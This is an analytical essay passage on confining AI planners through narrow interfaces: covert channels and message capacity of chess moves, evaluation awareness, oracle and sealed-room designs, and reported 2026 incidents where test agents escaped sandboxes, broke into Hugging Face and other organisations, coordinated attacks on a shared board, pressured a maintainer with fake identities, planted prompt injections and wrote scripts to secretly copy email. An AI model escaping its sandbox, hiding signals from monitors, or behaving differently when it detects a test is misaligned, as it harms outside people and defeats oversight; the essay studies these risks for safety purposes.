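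### Inferring a world from a few bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that a narrow channel is poor protection against a capable reasoner. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. After about a month and a half, the stars have sent 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture, and many come to believe that it shows objects in five-dimensional space.

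Ten years later a second picture supports that theory. By the seventh picture, the scientists can predict most of what they see. Over thousands of years, people infer that the senders are rather dim aliens running our universe as a simulation. They learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and get them to unknowingly mix the ingredients for tiny machines that humanity controls. From the first conversation on, all of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

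Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, measured against Solomonoff induction, the weighting of explanations that AIXI uses. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data can reveal only so much. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far too high to be reassuring.

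The computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the claim about the apple. Several of the objections concern what a camera can record:

- Information runs out quickly. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next frame adds almost nothing.
- The relevant effect is too small to see. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a carefully shielded balance to measure such attraction.
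- Other explanations look simpler. Two apples falling side by side seem not to attract each other at all, and a camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same fall.

titotal illustrates the post with a picture of an apple and another of grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could find in those pictures the laws of the world that produced them.

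titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be "under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory, while titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. Against the weaker claim, the objections show less, because a reasoner with enough time could list any short set of equations. The stronger claim matters more for confinement, since a planner that gives one explanation among billions a tiny probability cannot do much with it. On that claim titotal has the better argument. titotal also grants that a real system would be nowhere near as constrained as one with only a few frames to go on.

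Chess inputs carry less information than the inputs in the story. At 200 bits a game, a program would have to play about 21,000 games against outsiders, and remember them all, to receive as many bits as the first picture contains. AlphaZero, once trained, carries nothing from one game to the next, and neither does a language model whose harness starts each game with a fresh prompt. The protection comes from Yudkowsky's condition about correlation, because an opponent's moves depend on the opponent's skill and perhaps mood, and hardly at all on the computer that runs the game. The low number of bits is no protection, since 200 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis among 10⁶⁰.

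The story's humans also know a great deal before the first star flickers. They use mathematics, physics, computers and a theory of how minds evolve to interpret the message. They also have half a billion years, and the aliens eventually tell them how to reply. Their prior knowledge makes them more like a language model than AlphaZero, so the story is a better argument against relying on closed inputs to confine a planner that already knows a lot than to confine one that starts from nothing.

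### Telling a test from real use

Already, language models can often infer whether a conversation is real or part of a test, though their inputs seldom include this information. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and worry that a model might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured a model's performance. For each model, the researchers tried 20 questions on a fifth of the data and kept the combination of up to five that worked best. A record's score was the share of those questions on which the model chose "test".

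Success is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), with 1,000 records from 61 sources, found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

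Some of this ability may come from clues that have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that every model rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and that which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. They also point out that a direct question may make a model suspicious when it otherwise would not have been, and that nobody has checked whether the models answer honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from the conversations companies see.

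Other evidence comes from models' internal activity and unprompted reasoning, rather than from asking them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six models. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to this awareness.

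A model presumably recognises tests by the style of the prompt, because its training data included many examples of tests and of ordinary requests. A chess prompt that sets out the rules and dictates the format of the answer might well look like a test to it.

A closed channel has an advantage in testing, because a model cannot tell a test from real use if the harness sends exactly the same text in both. The model may assign some probability to being tested, but that probability will be the same in both cases. A chess harness can come close to this, but an agent that works on other people's files cannot, because real files differ from invented ones. Even in chess the match is incomplete, since human opponents reach positions that test opponents may not. A model could in principle behave differently in those positions, and a rare random lapse could escape any reasonable number of tests.

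### One channel, two planners

The protection a closed channel gives therefore depends on the planner that uses it. The comparison below assumes that the harness adds no names, dates or other details to the prompt.

| Fact | AlphaZero | Language model that receives only the game |
|---|---|---|
| That people exist | Nothing represents it | Known from training |
| The opponent's strength | Present in the moves, but not used | Can be estimated from the moves |
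| The opponent's name | Unknown | Unknown, barring a guess from a famous style |
| How computers and chess servers work | Nothing represents it | Known in general from training |
| The settings of this particular server | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether this game is a test | Nothing represents it | Can be guessed, but equally in a test and in real use if the text is identical |

Closed inputs and closed training together keep almost everything beyond the game from a planner trained from nothing. Such a planner can find a legal move with an outside effect only by accident, or because the effect helped it win during training, as in five-in-a-row. If the planner was trained on human text, closed inputs keep out only the details of the particular game being played. The model may know about a publicly described fault in the game software before the first move, and premise 2 is then the only protection.

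For simple games, a general model can write the player and then be removed. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write game-playing programs that ran without calling any language model. On 16 one-player games, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The finished player's knowledge is limited to its code, which a person can read. Lou and colleagues did not try this for chess or other two-player games, which usually require a program that also models the rules so that it can search through possible replies.

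## Narrow outputs read by people

AlphaGo learned nothing about the world beyond the board, but its moves changed how professionals play Go, even though its training did not reward this. A system that knew more about people might influence its readers deliberately, so anyone who relies on a narrow interface needs to know how much a short output can affect them. Computer security researchers began studying a version of this problem half a century ago.

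### Programs that leak without sending messages

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The operating system already stops the program from accessing anything the customer has not given it. The remaining danger is that the program leaks the data to its owner. A wrong result gives the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves none. The confinement problem is how to prevent leaks from any program, including one written to leak data.

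An operating system can stop a program from sending messages or saving files for its owner, but the owner still has to see the bill for the program's use. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $0 to $655.35, the program can choose among 65,536 amounts and so send 16 bits. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and says that eliminating it takes far more drastic measures.

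A program can signal by reading files. Some systems don't let a program write to a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens a file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. The sender uses a second file to announce that a bit is ready, and the receiver uses a third to confirm that it has read the bit. A program with no files to open can still signal by switching between heavy and light use of the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Noise doesn't prevent this. If the receiver misreads a signal with two possible values 40% of the time, it can still, in theory, get one reliable bit from about every 34 signals.

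Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel and the load on the machine a covert channel, one nobody intended to carry information. In chess, the moves are a legitimate channel and the thinking time is a covert one. His remedy for both is masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill in advance from published prices, and the program may refuse the job. The operating system slows the program down, or adds pointless disk activity, until the load matches what the customer specified. Where masking is too wasteful, the customer can limit the channel's capacity instead. Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

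A chess server could mask thinking time by releasing each move exactly one minute after the opponent's. It can't mask the moves, because a customer who could specify them in advance would not need the program. The same is true of any output that tells readers something they could not easily have worked out. For the moves, the only remaining protection is to limit how much information they can carry.

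### The capacity of a chess game

The calculation that gave 200 bits for an opponent's moves also works for the program's own. With an average of 35 legal moves to choose from, each move carries at most log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 bits, so 40 moves can carry about 205 bits to anyone watching, enough for 43 letters of the alphabet. The limit depends on the number of legal moves, not the length of AlphaZero's list, since a free choice among all 4,672 entries would carry 12.2 bits.

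A program that used all 205 bits would have to choose every move to encode the message, and it would lose. If it chose between its two best moves each time, it could send 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion messages. Thinking time could carry more information than the moves. A program that chose a delay of 1 to 60 whole seconds could send up to 5.9 bits per move, unless the server released the moves on a fixed schedule.

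Even with enough capacity, a program can send a signal only if someone receives it and knows the code. Receiving it is easy when a company publishes the games. In Lampson's case, the owner wrote the program and so fixed the code in advance, but no one has agreed on a code with a chess program that wasn't designed to leak. Two copies of a general model might settle on the same code without communicating, for example by numbering the legal moves alphabetically, because each would make the same prediction about which code the other would choose. This is speculation, though Lampson's approach of treating every program as hostile would allow for it.

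A sender also needs a motive and something to say. Lampson's program leaks because its owner wants the data. AlphaZero's score depends only on the game, so choosing a move for its message instead of its strength would tend to lower the score. It also has no secrets to send, since it has learned only about chess. Someone watching with the same program could predict the probability of each move and would learn little from seeing it played. So although AlphaZero's games have room for a message, there is no reason to think they contain one.

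An answer to a question is different, because the question establishes what each possible output means. If a hospital's managers have decided to follow a machine's advice on whether to close a ward, one bit can close the ward. Capacity limits how many different answers the machine can give, but not what people do after reading them.

### A box with a question slot

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an Oracle AI, a powerful system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The designers put the system in a box with one output channel for its answers. If the box is perfect, the oracle can affect the outside world only through its readers.

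The main objection is that even a narrow output may be enough to persuade its reader to release the AI. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists manipulation, bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence among the ways an oracle might do this. It also mentions informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the person playing the supervisor surprisingly often. Games between volunteers are weak evidence about real supervisors, but they do not support a design that depends on the reader resisting persuasion.

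An oracle can also influence events without trying to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people see a prediction, investors and customers respond, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been otherwise plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The only published prediction that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would therefore learn to predict 10.5. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may choose the wording that makes its answer come true.

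Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, whose reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the prediction, F is the true value and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². I is 1 on the rare occasions when software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores it. On all other occasions I is 0, and the software shuts the oracle down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when it has no readers, so it gains nothing by influencing them. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its error on published predictions did not fall to zero. It would say 6 for the company that then earns 7.8.

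The confinement here comes from the planner's objective, and the answer can be any length. This works only for questions whose answers software can later score without being open to manipulation. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the software hides the answer. They must not ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's reply.

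### An oracle with a prewritten list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle's answers. The designers write a list of permitted answers, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no", and leave out any that might lead to the oracle's release. They assume the worst case, in which escaping earns the oracle the highest possible reward and some output would let it escape. The guarantee resembles the closure proof for chess, because no oracle, however capable, can choose a dangerous output that is not on the list.

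In their example, the AI is given a list of n companies and names the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. If that company finishes in place r, the AI scores (n − r)/(n − 1). With ten companies, naming the best scores 1, the fourth best 0.67 and the worst 0.

Each reward must depend only on the next answer. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this could happen with two oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They could ask each oracle for half of the answer. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the escape. The safe procedure is to check, reward and shut down the first oracle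 before starting the second. This is possible only for questions that divide into parts people can check separately.

A chess game has the structure they warn against, since the player makes 40 choices, each from a short list, and gets one reward at the end. This is harmless as long as the moves change only the board, but an oracle's answers affect the world because people act on them.

The design's weakest assumption is therefore that someone knows every answer on the list is safe to act on. For general messages, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous one and allowing only shorter ones, but they give no method for estimating it. The oracle can also determine an outcome instead of predicting it. If investors buy whichever shares it names, it can make an unlikely winner likely by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best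 answer stays the same after publication.

They also suggest using such an oracle to choose from a list of research projects. People would fund the project it picks and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. This would be useful if the oracle's judgment were much better than the funders'. But it could select only projects people had already thought of, and the funders would have to be willing to run any project on the list.

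### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let the system write free text but control when that text can reach the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, every remaining reward in the episode becomes 0 and the episode ends before the door opens.

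BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode, which is fixed before the operator can do anything outside, so no plan that works through the outside world can increase it. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's reward. The confinement depends on both the interface and the objective. An agent that also maximised reward from later episodes would have a reason to influence what the operator does outside, and so would one that could reach the outside world during an episode.

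The room has to keep the operator from communicating with the outside, so the confinement problem now applies to a person. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in the gaps between them. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Machinery in the supports dampens vibrations and adds noise, which limits how many bits the operator could send out by moving, much as Lampson proposed limiting the capacity of a covert channel. They also consider neutrinos as a channel, but a human body stops only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

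Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns. They also prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with "benign" models approaches 1 as a penalty in its prior beliefs becomes more severe. In a benign model, BoMAI's rewards don't depend on anything its actions cause outside the room during the episode.

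The penalty deals with a mistake the agent could make about its reward. The agent might believe its reward is whatever the operator gives, or whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit its experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent with the second belief might trick the operator into having someone alter the stored number after the operator leaves. BoMAI therefore gives less initial weight to models that need more memory to simulate events during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, needing ten more cells reduces a model's initial weight to 1/1,024 of what it would otherwise be.

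This works only if models that track the outside world during an episode need more memory than the true model does, which Cohen and colleagues assume. As preliminary evidence, they compared successful neural networks from a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments tended to be larger. They present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, which makes the algorithm "wildly intractable" in their words.

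The theorem describes the long run, and only an informal argument covers the period before that. According to this argument, the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same room and still claims only that BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious".

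A more practical objection is that the operator eventually leaves with BoMAI's answer. BoMAI gains nothing from steering what happens next or from preventing harm. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, who may not notice that a solution is wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that such deception isn't dangerous in itself, and that people can learn from it by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best case against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, but point out that an operator can defeat a threat of damage in the outside world by doing nothing after leaving. That doesn't protect an operator who trusts a design with a hidden flaw and builds it.

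### An oracle that can only prove theorems

In Yudkowsky's provability oracle, described on the wiki page *Relevant limited AI*, people see only one bit of output. They choose a theorem and give it to a system in a shielded box. The system outputs a formal proof, which goes only to a simple verifier whose exact code the system doesn't know. The verifier prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof.

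This bit is safer than a "yes" from the list-limited oracle because, if the verifier works, a 1 means that the theorem is provable, whatever the system's objective. A system with bad intentions can only withhold a proof, and a 0 might also mean that it failed to find one, so the reader should draw no conclusion from a 0. The guarantee depends on the verifier, and Lean's kernel has had faults that let it accept false theorems. The timing of the bit is also a covert channel, which people can mask by printing the result at a fixed time.

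The usual objection is that knowing whether a theorem is provable isn't useful enough. *Relevant limited AI* sets the demanding standard that a limited AI should be able to help prevent a catastrophe from other, unrestricted AI. Nobody has stated a plan for doing this with a superhuman ability to recognise provable theorems. People could agree to build only provability oracles, but the page argues that humanity cannot coordinate well enough to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely.

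*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the idea to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. One example is whether some route through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, since a verifier only has to check that a proposed route visits every city and add up the distances. The oracle's user learns that a route exists but not what it is, though they could find it by asking a few hundred narrower questions, such as whether a short enough route begins by going from Paris to Lyon.

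That procedure gives the oracle back some freedom. If many routes are short enough, it can withhold proofs for some and so choose which one the user gets. This hardly matters for a delivery van, but it could matter a great deal if the user were recovering the design of a molecule or a computer program, because the verifier checks only the properties that somebody thought to specify. When only one solution exists, the oracle can withhold it but can't replace it with another.

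### Why narrowness costs usefulness

These proposals share a drawback. For a fixed question and fixed reader habits, let W(o) be what happens in the world after the reader sees answer o. If L is the set of possible answers, the oracle can bring about only the outcomes W(o) for o in L, so the worst and best it can do are the worst and best outcomes in that set. Removing answers from L can therefore lower the greatest possible harm but never raise the greatest possible benefit.

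| Design | What reaches the reader | What the guarantee depends on | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracle | Any answer | A perfect box and a reader who resists persuasion | Direct action by the system |
| List-limited oracle | One entry from a prewritten list | Safe entries and a separate reward for each answer | Ideas that nobody has listed |
| Sealed-room agent | Free text, which leaves only after the episode | A closed room, rewards for one episode only, and the assumption about memory | Speed, and any help that needs contact with the outside during an episode |
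| Proof-only oracle | One bit | A sound verifier | The proof itself, and any question people can't state formally |

Some restrictions, however, sacrifice less usefulness than others for the same gain in safety. A verifier removes false answers, which have little value to an honest user, so proof checking adds more safety and sacrifices less usefulness than a blind limit on length would. Discarding the proof sacrifices more, because mathematicians often learn more from a proof than from the fact that one exists. Arbital describes a corresponding difficulty for designers of oracles, who have to restrict the options until the domain really is narrow for the system and also have to know that they have succeeded.

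The claim that no safe narrow output is worth having is plausible only if "worth having" means able to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that "oracle" also has a more modest meaning, a component that other systems or people consult about one kind of task. By that standard, narrow outputs are already useful. A checked proof lets people rely on a result without trusting whoever or whatever found it, although they still have to trust the checker. Checked proofs could also help to build the other boxes. Cohen and colleagues specify a formally verified operating system for their sealed room, meaning one with a machine-checked proof that it does what its designers specified.

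Chess analysis is useful for a similar reason. A player can test a surprising suggestion by trying the replies on a board, and bad advice usually leads to nothing worse than a lost game. Neither example meets the demand for an AI that could prevent a catastrophe, and most proposals for meeting it widen the output again. For instance, an oracle that suggests which theorems are worth proving would be far more useful to researchers than one that only confirms their theorems, but it would also be choosing what they work on.

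## Agents with shells, browsers and free text

People can decide not to act on an oracle's answer, but they usually have no such chance with an agent that has a shell, because the harness runs each command as soon as the language model has written it. All three premises of the interface argument look different for such an agent.

### The premises applied to a shell

Premise 1 is that only outputs on the action list have any effect. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, the test environment gave an agent a shell, Python, a browser and a tool for installing software packages. Separate software controlled the network connection. The agent still acted only by writing text, so premise 1 was true, but it excluded almost nothing because a programming language can express anything a computer can do.

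Premise 2 requires an equivalent of the rules of chess, and the only candidates are the sandbox and the permissions. In a chess program, a move can do only what a programmer has provided for, but an agent's command can do whatever the computer can do unless the sandbox or the permissions block it. An oversight in a sandbox therefore usually lets a dangerous command work, whereas an oversight in a chess program usually stops a legal move from working.

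The closure proof could still apply in principle. Let S be the set of states in which everything outside the sandbox is as it would have been without the agent. If every command in every reachable state leads to a state in S, the sandbox confines any agent, however capable. The corresponding claim is easy to check for AlphaZero's chess, but for a shell someone would have to verify the operating system, the sandboxing software, and every outside service the agent may contact.

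Agents need outside services to be of much use. A programming agent, for instance, has to install packages from public registries on the internet. OpenAI ran its own package service, so that agents contacted the service and only the service contacted the internet. This is more cautious than a direct connection, but it made the service part of the transition function, and one agent could read what another had stored there. NetHack's bones files link one game to the next in the same way. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but from May 2026 agents left one another notes in the package service, at first using only the access that OpenAI had given them.

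Premise 3, that the inputs carry only game states, can fail even without a browser, because an agent can use a shell to inspect its surroundings. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A sandbox may therefore restrict what an agent can change much more than what it can find out.

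### Instructions written by strangers

A browser exposes an agent to text from anyone who can publish a web page. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows text written by a third party as if it were an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains a line, in type too pale for a person to notice, that tells any AI reading it to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. An agent that can send email may forward them, while one that can only write summaries will at worst write a bad summary.

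The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the record of its own earlier steps and the contents of the page as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train their models to follow instructions only from the right people. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it the way the legal-move mask enforces the rules of chess. Super Mario World had a similar weakness, since the console stored both instructions and data as numbers. A language model will usually treat a web page as information rather than instructions, but an attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

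A chess opponent's move carries about five bits of information, while a web page of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to 8,300. The larger difference is that a web page can contain requests in the same language as the agent's instructions, and a chess position cannot.

Prompt injection also weakens the rival explanation, that the planner confines the system. An opponent's moves cannot change AlphaZero's objective, because its designers wrote the scoring rule and training finished before the match. A general agent gets its task from its input, so anyone who writes part of that input can try to substitute a different task. If the attempt succeeds, the agent applies all its planning skill to the new task, which may be harmful even if the original was not.

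Training a model to resist prompt injection may have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The agent wrote them after its context (the text it had been working from) was reset. OpenAI suspected that training against prompt injection had caused the behaviour but was not certain.

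### Three tests that reached real systems

Companies and governments test whether models can break into computers by having them try in purpose-built environments. For these tests they commonly switch off the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and outputs, to measure what the model itself can do. A classifier is the closest thing a language model has to a legal-move mask, but it only estimates whether an output is dangerous and can be wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that such tests had reached real people or organisations.

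OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe the most extensive case, which occurred during ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents began leaving notes in the package service in May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. An alert in late June led OpenAI's staff to this activity, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents exploited another, previously unknown fault and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

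OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Most of it came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material for solving their tasks. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, this differs from self-play because no path runs from AlphaZero's moves through another company's servers to its score. In ExploitGym such a path could exist, since an agent's commands could reach the servers, the servers could provide an answer, and the answer could affect the score. That could give the agents a reason to attack Hugging Face even though their objective didn't mention it.

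Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When a chess program is losing, the game can end in defeat, because the rules allow for it. The agents rarely gave up, and some that used more reasoning effort tried riskier strategies.

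*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the investigation. In a summary of it, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the board. Cheating on tests is common beyond this incident. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

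The board also gave the agents a new source of instructions. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused after reasoning that neither the system nor the user had asked for an attack on outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals passed on by other agents. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent in the same test.

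OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, in six of which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In one run a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests run by Irregular. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

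AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. It also tried to plant prompt injections where other AI systems might read them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Proposals for a boxed oracle depend on a reader who resists persuasion. The maintainer did resist, but AISI admits that in several cases little besides human vigilance stood in the agents' way.

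| Test | What the designers believed about the internet | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, apart from a controlled package service | The service had faults that let agents through |
| Anthropic | Closed | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Open | Open |

### Cases since the summer

Similar reports have continued, some from outside the companies that build the models. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) covers a breach at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. On 30 October, records were taken in bulk from one of its internal sales tools. A security researcher then came forward and said that an agent they were testing had left its sandbox and reached WorkOS unintentionally. WorkOS listed four of its own security gaps that had let the agent in. The account of the escape relies on the researcher's word.

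In October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A research company, Trajectory Labs, had asked them for the official answers to problems that do not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article, reports that when the researchers moved the test to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Because the task was impossible by design, the experiment shows what agents can do under extreme pressure but provides little evidence about ordinary work.

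### Open where the designers thought them closed

One interpretation of these incidents is that the interface was at fault. The designers believed an environment was closed when it was not, and the agents used the opening. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, points out that the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another. Anthropic judges its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

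This is convincing for Anthropic's runs. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. If the connection had been closed as planned, the runs would not have affected any of the three organisations, whichever model was running.

AISI's incident doesn't fit the reading, because AISI knew that the internet was open and was relying on the planner to infer what was off limits. The planner failed to do so in ten runs. The agents' instructions did not tell them to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) or to use the internet only for tools. AISI explains that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, had not clearly needed such instructions. OpenAI's account of the same test says that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several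 systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

OpenAI's incident challenges the original argument most. The environment was closed only for agents that could not find the faults in the package service, which were presumably there for weaker models too. The closure proof does not depend on which planner is used, but a sandbox with an undiscovered fault may confine one model and not its successor.

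AISI has since tested newer models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted route to the target. It kept the internet off during the tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

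The simulation had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so it is weak evidence about whether models could break into a real company. It is better evidence that designers cannot judge whether a network is closed without knowing which model is inside it. The configuration error is also another case of an environment that differed from its designers' plan.

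### Different models behind one interface

The other reading is that the planner matters once the interface is open. The two can be separated as factors:

P(outside action) = P(a route exists) × P(the agent finds and uses it, given that it exists)

In chess the first factor is close to zero, so the second hardly matters. In AISI's July test the first factor was 1 because every agent had internet access, so the differences between models came from the second. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's.

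| AISI test | Model | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| July, real internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| July, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| July, real internet | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| September, simulated internet | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| September, simulated internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| September, simulated internet | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

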